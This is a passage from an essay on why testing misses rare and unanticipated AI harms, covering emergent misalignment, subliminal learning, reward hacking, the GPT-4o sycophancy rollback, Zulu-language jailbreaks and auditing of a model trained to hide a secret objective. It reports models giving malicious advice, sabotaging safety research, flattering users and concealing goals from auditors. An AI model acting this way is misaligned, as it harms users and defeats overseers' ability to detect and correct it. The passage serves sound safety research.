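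Building tests from past conversations reduces this last problem. OpenAI uses a similar method, which it calls deployment simulation, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

Newer methods make a rare failure common, then use the known change in probabilities to calculate the original rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to build deliberately unsafe versions of a model and use them to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, then shift its word probabilities back in the direction of the earlier version until failures are frequent. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.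 With about 1,000 scored replies, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

Their method needs both versions of the model and its internal probabilities, which developers have but most outsiders lack. Eshra and colleagues only need to send prompts and read replies, but their prompts are artificial, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes training the system itself so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast.

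All of these methods need somebody to specify the failure first, so they improve only directed testing. Tools that search without a fixed target generally do not produce a failure rate.

### The billion-hour problem

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

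In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system against a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they tested one copy of the system, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

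Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method. They calculate that if a program has run for some time without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, it has only an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. More generally, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of running another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count replies instead of hours, 10,000 clean replies give about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the next billion will all be clean.

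An observer may have other evidence, such as the safety of the developer's earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record adds less than one might hope. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other information, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has released ten safe models would have about a 92 per cent chance of making the eleventh safe, and even that holds only if the new model is like the old ones.

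Repairs bring diminishing returns because the most common faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so some of the earlier evidence no longer applies, and AI companies face this uncertainty with every update.

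AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many thousands of copies of a model. At a billion replies a day, a test of three billion replies equals three days' use, which is expensive but not absurd. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computing had made very large tests possible, but argued that the doubt is then about whether the testing equipment and the scoring can be trusted. For AI this is the harder problem, because no team of people can read three billion replies. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how low the failure rate has to be, and many AI faults are mild enough that a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable.

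### Harms that more tests will not reveal

Some models can recognise that they are being tested. Transformer reports that, for this reason, the evaluator Apollo Research declined to treat GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

Tests can miss slow harm simply because they are too short. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three covers only the number of patients. If a harm takes a year of regular use to develop, watching 52 people for a week cannot replace watching one person for a year. Likewise, a company can generate a billion test conversations in a day without learning how a year of confiding in a chatbot affects a person.

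Longer studies also have limits. If researchers followed 3,000 users for a year and none suffered a particular harm, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or 1.2 million people among 1.2 billion users. For more common problems such as loneliness, researchers would also need a comparison group, because many people become lonely for reasons unrelated to AI. By the time they had results, the company would probably have replaced the model.

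Other harms come from how parts interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some complex systems, small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the parts depend on one another so closely that the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Leveson went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) and argued that an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of its legs unfolding triggered a sensor signal, which the software treated as a landing, shutting off the engines in mid-air. The sensors were known to give such signals, and the software followed its specification.

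Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers cannot establish it by testing each part alone. They can test combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly as parts are added. An AI assistant with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs of tools and 19,600 sets of three, even ignoring the order in which it uses them. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced AI have so far made comparatively little use of system safety engineering, Leveson's field.

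The parts may also belong to different companies. Suppose ten employers each screen job applications with an AI model that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good candidates. If the ten models make unrelated mistakes, a good candidate has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model, and it judges each application the same way every time, the chance is 1 in 10. A test at any one employer would show the same 10 per cent error rate in both cases.

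## Three AI risks that were found late

Three well-documented cases from 2025 show who eventually finds the faults that tests miss, and how. In two of them, researchers discovered properties of language models through experiments outside any company's release process. The third involved a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, which OpenAI released even though its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time.

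### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2024 Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, was studying how accurately language models can describe themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how the group fine-tuned models on risky choices, such as preferring a 50 per cent chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The models became more likely to choose risky options and described their own approach as bold, although the examples never used words like "risk". The team then tried the same method with computer code, assembling 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

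Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports that after this training GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, wrote insecure code about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. They asked it to rate its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want from it, and it answered 40. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, told his wife, who suggested asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused. But when the team tried harmless questions, the answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

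Many safety tests check whether a model declines dangerous requests. This model declined to help with napalm but gave malicious answers to harmless questions. The team named the effect emergent misalignment and published the finding in February 2025. The work appeared in the journal *Nature* in January 2026, as announced in Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026).

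The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team had picked because they brought out the behaviour, and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set chosen in advance. Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that essentially none of the original GPT-4o's thousands of answers were misaligned. By the rule of three, if 3,000 answers included no misaligned ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is far below 5.9 per cent.

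To find out what in the training data was responsible, the researchers trained other copies of the model on altered versions of it.

| Training data | Result | Idea it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same requests, answered with secure code | At most 1 or 2 per cent misaligned answers | Any narrow training on code has this effect |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, for example for a class on computer security | Misalignment mostly disappears | Insecure code is enough by itself |
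| Examples of complying with dangerous requests | The model complies with such requests but rarely gives malicious answers to harmless questions | The model has only stopped refusing |
| Insecure code when the prompt contains a trigger, secure code otherwise | Misalignment appears only with the trigger | An ordinary test would reveal the fault |

The version with the security class is the most informative because the code is still insecure but the assistant is no longer deceiving anyone. This suggests that the model learned what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote them.

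Researchers had already shown, from 2023 on, that a little fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless. But the comparison with the compliant model shows that emergent misalignment is a different fault, and Evans told 80,000 Hours in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. Before releasing the result, his team surveyed researchers without telling them what it had found, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans calls this a little survey, while *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes a pre-registered survey of experts, meaning that the researchers fixed its plan in advance. A survey cannot prove that nobody had the idea, but this is better evidence than most claims of surprise have, because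 the team collected the predictions before hindsight could influence them.

The team noticed the effect in November 2024, six months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Evans suspects that the original GPT-4 would have shown it too, in which case it went unnoticed for well over a year. He does not think it was hard to find. Companies missed it because they were testing the models they planned to release, and the fault appears only after a model is trained further on certain kinds of data. Customers do train models further, so the risk was real, but no list of dangers gave companies a reason to test for this. Testing a smaller, cheaper model would not have helped much either, because GPT-4o mini, trained on the same data, showed misalignment only when the researchers asked it for code.

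### Why one bad habit spreads

In June 2025, OpenAI published its own investigation, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. Advice with subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and people checking the data are also more likely to miss subtle errors. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

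Wang and colleagues looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which people can interpret. They compared 2.1 million patterns before and after the bad training and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see which ones produced malicious answers. Ten stood out, and the most powerful corresponded to what the researchers called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better, so the pattern contributed to the misalignment.

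This explanation fits Evans's own, which is that a language model learns from its pre-training text to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on insecure code makes the assistant's character worse. But that does not explain why the model behaves badly in general rather than only when writing code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers an answer. Researchers can produce a narrowly bad model by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, training favours the generally bad version, because it fits the examples better and small changes to its weights affect it less. Evans adds that the pre-training text probably contains few characters who are kind and honest about everything except Python programming.

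*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that these explanations depend too heavily on particular datasets and on subjective ways of manipulating a model's internal activity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) observes that the rival explanations make different predictions, but that researchers have supported each one with different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

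Domingues and colleagues also question the percentages. In the usual method, a second AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. The misalignment rate can change substantially with a different judge or cut-off, even if the answers stay the same. They built a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and applied it to eight models and thirteen training sets. Some models with almost the same overall rate misbehaved in very different ways. But models trained on harmless versions of the same data showed almost no effect. The phenomenon is therefore well established, but the "20 per cent" figure describes only one model's answers to eight questions under one scoring rule.

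### From an artificial experiment to real training

In a study released on 21 November 2025, Anthropic tested a more realistic way for a model to learn to misbehave than training on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code, which no company would do deliberately. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for instance by making a coding exercise register as passed without solving the problem. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the researchers taught a model to cheat in this way and that it then misbehaved well beyond coding. It cooperated with hackers in some tests and tried to undermine research on AI safety. In another test, a hacking group offered to free the model from its restrictions in return for secret access to a system. The model declined, but in its written reasoning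 it considered that refusing might be a missed opportunity.

The exercises came from Anthropic's normal training setup, and models do learn to cheat on such exercises unprompted, so this is a more plausible accident than the insecure code. But the researchers running the experiment wanted cheating to happen. The evidence from OpenAI is also milder. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. When they fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

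Evans gives one example that nobody created deliberately. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. In 2026 it emerged that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models were somewhat malicious themselves, which the company had not intended or realised. Anthropic did not offer these models to the public, but it was using them in its safety work, so a tool for directed testing had a latent fault.

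Two remedies looked very effective at first. Wang and colleagues found that further training on about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad example during training and removed it when the model was in use. This greatly reduced misalignment in three settings. Because the instruction already accounted for the bad behaviour, training did not have to change the assistant's general character as much. The security-class version of the insecure code probably works for the same reason. Anthropic drew a related lesson from its own study and said it would stop treating reward hacking as strictly unethical in future training.

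However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such remedies can leave the fault in place and narrow the conditions under which it appears. Models that Tan's method had apparently cured became misaligned again when given an instruction stating that they write insecure code. Evans describes another experiment in which his team mixed poisonous seafood recipes into a much larger set of normal recipes. The resulting model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when a user asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

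A company that applied one of these remedies and repeated its usual tests would find no problem. The risk would be latent again, and the company would have more reason than before to think it was gone. Evans thinks testing across a very wide range of subjects might at least raise suspicion, since methods for detecting misalignment directly from a model's internal structure do not yet work well.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

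Companies often train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. This is a cheap way to copy the larger model's abilities, but it could also copy its faults. An obvious precaution is to remove any output in which a fault is visible. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Evans and colleagues reported that faults can be passed on even after this filtering, an effect they called subliminal learning.

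In their best-known experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it continue thousands of lists of random numbers, and threw out any reply that contained something other than properly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on about 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

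The preference for owls did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different companies' models. If owls had some obscure association with certain numbers, another company's model should have picked it up too, since all these models learn from similar text. The transfer depended on the two models having the same starting point, which suggests that the signal lies in how that particular network produces numbers.

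Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. If the student takes one small training step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether the two point the same way:

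Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, and it moves the student partly in the same direction whenever the two outputs differ. The calculation does not depend on the subject of the input, which is why lists of numbers can pass on a liking for owls. A student that starts with different weights has a different J, so the two tables no longer combine into a square and the result can be negative.

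The theorem covers a single small step and gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes the trait is in the teacher's weights, whereas in many experiments researchers create the teacher just by giving a model an instruction such as "You love owls". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that helps close this gap by showing that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector.

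There is less evidence that nobody foresaw subliminal learning than there is for emergent misalignment, because there is no comparable survey. Cloud and colleagues used a model from the GPT-4.1 family, which OpenAI had released only three months earlier, but distillation had been common for about a decade. Similar effects also occur in tiny neural networks, as Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, notes. A university group with one computer could therefore have discovered the effect years before. Tests and filters missed it because they look for a trait in the meaning of the text, which was irrelevant here.

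### How robust is the effect?

Cloud and colleagues published a final version in 2026. Press coverage that June focused on violent tendencies, a more worrying trait than a preference for owls. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that models can pick up these tendencies from data with no reference to violence. That same month, a group at the University of Chicago argued that the effect is fragile.

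Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied a cheap fine-tuning method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction, so that

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, r is their rank (how thin they are) and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, a liking for cats passed across best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. At very low or very high ranks the effect weakened, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Their interpretation is that at certain ranks the student can match the teacher's digits only by means of a change that also affects its taste in animals.

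The context mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues tested the Chinese model Qwen, which receives a default instruction that it is Qwen. At rank 32, a student trained and questioned with this instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. Questioned without the instruction, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9 per cent.

These results show that subliminal learning happens less reliably than the owl experiment suggests, and that a company could reduce the risk by training all the weights. But LoRA is popular because it is cheap, and a company may well use the same standing instruction in training and in its product. The strongest early results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA was responsible. Testers are also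 more likely to miss a trait that appears only under one instruction.

Later studies have extended the effect. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that learned, from 50,000 examples, to predict the output of a small random network with 420 weights. A student with the same base model acquired some of this ability from 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after the researchers had removed every reference to the task. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer between different base models is possible when the teacher's answers cover a broad enough range of subjects. A shared base model therefore appears to make transfer much easier without being strictly required.

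Defences mostly require people to know what they are defending against. Tan and colleagues had some early success in blocking the transfer by describing the unwanted trait in an instruction during training. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that such methods work only if the developer already knows the trait, which limits their use against a fault that nobody has noticed in the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* takes a more open-ended approach and identifies acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without needing the training data.

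### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by Friday all ChatGPT users had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

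The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, so this was partly the kind of fault Leveson describes, in which acceptable parts cause problems when combined.

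OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users who still have the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. But some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease.

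The A/B test could not have served as a neutral check. Flattery pleases people, so a test that counts approval tends to score a flattering model higher. The thumbs-up data had already brought the same bias into training, so the test favored the fault that training had introduced. Running the test on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

Much of this was foreseeable. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's specification for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Yet the tests that a model had to pass before release did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI also had not foreseen that these particular changes would together make the model so sycophantic.

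The discovery was also late in a different sense from the other two. OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after releasing the update. That speed supports the view that money spent on monitoring and quick repair can do more good than earlier research, at least for a fault that millions of people can see in their own conversations. But OpenAI's testers had noticed something before the release, and delaying it by a few days to follow up their remarks might have prevented the episode.

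OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### Emotional reliance and users in crisis

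A person can come to depend on a chatbot even if a tester would find no fault in it. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance before April 2025 but, as with sycophancy, had not made this work part of its release process.

In October 2025 OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for particular indicators and published estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress or attachment. It warned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to measure. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

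| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 1.2 million |

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the rates were the same among them, the last two rows would each come to 1.8 million people. The rates may well have changed, since the models and their users have changed.

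These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In any group of 800 million, many people will be suicidal or psychotic for reasons unconnected with a chatbot. Some of them will mention it in conversation, and a few may be better off for doing so. The attachment figure is closer to a possible effect of the product, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but attachment is not always harmful and may be strongest in people who were already isolated. The estimates do establish that the model's behaviour towards people in crisis matters on a very large scale, whatever caused the crisis.

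OpenAI also said that an update made with advice from more than 170 clinicians had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. This figure covers only the model's replies, so it does not show whether the people who read them recovered, got worse or sought help elsewhere.

In March 2025, a month before the flattering update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known attempt to measure effects on users. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to type or speak to it and to have a certain kind of conversation. Participants who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people.

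That result is an association, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, or both. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Causation is even harder to establish in an individual case, and it is one of the questions in the lawsuits that families have brought against OpenAI.

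OpenAI already runs A/B tests, which could separate cause from association for some of these questions. An A/B test assigns versions of a model to users at random, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the version. In April 2025 the company used one to compare ratings and patterns of use. It could use the same design to check whether one version leads to more signs of attachment or distress than another. The test would have to run for months to detect a slow effect, whereas the April update reached everyone within two days.

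## Why the search has to be broad

Truthful AI found emergent misalignment while studying how well models describe themselves, and nobody had asked it to look for malicious advice. This supports the argument's third premise, that broad inquiry finds more latent and unanticipated risks than directed testing, but a single discovery could be luck. "Broad" is also vague, because a study can be broad in its questions, disciplines, participants or settings and still be narrow in the others.

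### Four kinds of breadth

A directed test measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. An open question, such as what has changed since the last version of a model, can turn up a behaviour that nobody had named. Answers depended heavily on the form of the question in a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers picked harms from a list, their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime, the same as the British public's in an earlier survey. When they wrote down the one thing that worried them most, their answers fell into about 50 categories, and the largest, malicious use, made up only 10.6 per cent. Many of these worries are too general to test, so they do not strictly anticipate a risk, but they suggest where to look.

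People trained in different disciplines notice different effects. An engineer can check whether a photo filter edits faces convincingly, while a psychologist might ask how seeing herself made slimmer and lighter-skinned affects a teenager. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that developers need social scientists from the start. Its main precedent, social media and teenagers' mental health, is less clear-cut, and the paper acknowledges that the causal evidence is limited. It also reports that researchers inside Facebook and Instagram had found design changes that would help, but that the changes reduced advertising revenue and the company closed the teams. The company already had the expertise and neglected what its researchers found, so involving more disciplines would not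 have solved the problem.

It matters who does the testing because testers can only try what occurs to them, in the languages they speak. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests from English into other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 per cent of them in English and about half in Zulu. Developers knew about the danger of such requests, but their safety training and tests had not covered them adequately in Zulu. Davies and colleagues cite a similar case from Safiya Noble's research on Google Search between 2011 and 2013. When someone began typing a question about Black women, Google offered racist and sexist suggestions that an engineer who never typed those words would not have seen.

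Studying a system in varied settings and over long periods exposes harms that depend on how people use it or that build up slowly. Detecting these harms also requires records from before they began. Once most pupils use a chatbot for their essays, nobody can measure how the same pupils would have written without one. Researchers therefore have to collect baseline data before they know what it will be for, which is hard to justify in a grant application.

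### The gas that passed every test

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable, non-flammable and low in toxicity. They would have passed a test for toxicity or flammability. But their stability also let them last long enough to reach the upper atmosphere and damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

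The British scientist James Lovelock told Web of Stories that he measured CFCs to find out whether the summer haze over his Wiltshire village was smog. He used them as a marker because they come only from human industry, and was not investigating whether they were dangerous. Hazy air contained three times as much as clear air. He also found CFCs in Atlantic air arriving in Ireland, and wondered whether they were building up all over the world. When he applied for a grant to measure them on a voyage to Antarctica, a reviewer called the proposal bogus because nobody could detect such tiny amounts. Research council officials let him travel on the council's ship anyway. In 1971 his home-made instrument found the gas CFC-11 all the way south.

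Lovelock then misjudged his own discovery. The obituary *James Lovelock (1919–2022)* reports that he wrote in *Nature* that the presence of these compounds was "no conceivable hazard".

The American chemist F. Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements in January 1972 at a workshop in Florida. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had organised the workshops to bring chemists and meteorologists together, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' research profile of Rowland. Rowland asked what would eventually happen to the gas, and a young researcher, Mario Molina, chose to work on the problem with him. Rowland says in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) that neither of them had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

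They found that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, which drift upwards for decades until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the same cycle in 1973, but they were studying volcanoes and the planned space shuttle's exhaust. Molina and Rowland connected it to a product that industry was releasing at about a million tons a year, and published the result in June 1974.

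Their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and so did not predict the ozone loss over Antarctica. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1956. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* describes how Jonathan Shanklin compared new readings with old ones for an open day, expecting to show visitors that nothing had changed. Instead he found a steady decline, from an October average of 300 to 320 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. The cause turned out to be reactions on the surfaces of clouds that form in the extreme cold. Shanklin, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner published the finding in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later.

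| Work | Who paid | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock's measurements | Lovelock spent a few hundred pounds, and the research council provided the berth and his fare home | Finding out whether CFCs were accumulating |
| Molina and Rowland's chemistry | The US Atomic Energy Commission | Mainly research with radioactive tracers, from which it let Rowland divert some funds |
| The Halley ozone record | British public funds | Routine observation of the atmosphere |

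None of these people was testing a product, but industry did pay for some research. *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, in Perfumer & Flavorist, describes an industry programme on the environmental effects of CFCs that began between 1970 and 1974, before Molina and Rowland's paper. Once that paper had described a danger, the manufacturers were willing to investigate it. They expanded the programme and provided more than $1.5 million in 1975, according to the report.

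UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the agreement to limit CFCs would have come five to ten years later without the Halley discovery. But the case is famous because the research succeeded, and there is no list of the voyages and weather records that revealed nothing. The case shows that broad inquiry can find a very large danger that product tests miss, but not how often it does.

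### Do varied searchers beat the best ones?

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". They imagined searchers looking for the highest point in a landscape. Each has a fixed rule for moving uphill and stops when the rule finds nothing higher. In a group, when one member stops, another carries on from there, and the group stops only when nobody can find a higher point.

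Hong and Page assumed that no single searcher always finds the best solution, that someone in the population can improve on any worse solution, and that one type of searcher is best on average. If a group consists of the best performers from a very large pool drawn at random, with repeats, they will all be copies of the single best type, so the group will get stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random group almost certainly contains every type, so someone can always improve on the current solution until the group finds the best one.

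They also ran simulations on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights between 0 and 100. In one version, ten randomly chosen searchers reached an average height of about 94.5, while the ten best reached 92.6.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content. It compares a group that is assumed to always be able to improve with clones of a searcher that sometimes cannot. She attributed the simulation result to the usefulness of randomness in search algorithms, and denied that we can learn anything about groups of people from either result. In later simulations, Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) found that the best performers do win on smoother landscapes, where a method that works in one place tends to work nearby.

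Thompson's criticism does not affect a simpler point, which holds without the theorem. The value of another searcher depends on what the others miss. If two experts each find the same 60 of a model's 100 faults, the second adds nothing. A weaker tester who finds only 30 of the 100, but whose finds are unrelated to theirs, would on average catch 12 of the 40 they missed.

In Hong and Page's model, every searcher recognises a better solution on finding it, but Lovelock had the crucial data and saw no hazard. A broad search for unanticipated risks therefore also needs people who can recognise a hazard in what others have found, and a way for them to hear about those findings.

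### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested open-ended search on a model they had deliberately made faulty. They trained it on made-up documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit such flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Its secret objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not that helped the user.

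Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it could examine the model's behaviour, internal activity and training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

Only one team lost, so it is hard to separate the effects of access and skill. The training data was also unusually revealing, since it contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. By contrast, the insecure code that caused emergent misalignment did not describe the behavior it produced. A team searching that code might have noticed the security holes without guessing that the model would recommend antifreeze.

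Working without the data may be even harder with other models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated the hidden objective in a freely available model. Two ways of prompting the original model had revealed information about the flaws, in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples respectively. Both almost always failed on the copy after it was trained to conceal the objective. Outside researchers usually have to work without such data, and often lack legal protection.

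The game shows that people can find a fault nobody has described to them. No team worked from a list of known dangers, so the game cannot show that open-ended search finds more than searching from such a list. The teams also had an advantage over real auditors because they knew there was something to find.

### Automated auditors

Few companies could assign four teams to every new model, so researchers have built AI agents to do similar work. Anthropic released three in July 2025. One investigates a model in depth, another writes evaluations, and the third holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. The main results so far come from models with planted faults.

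| Search | Measured yield |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator on the four-team game, working alone | Solved it in 13 per cent of attempts |
| Many copies of the investigator, with pooled findings | 42 per cent |
| Anthropic's conversational agent | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
| A simple agent on 56 test models, using ordinary chat | Identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs |
| The same agent with its best extra tool | 58.0 per cent |
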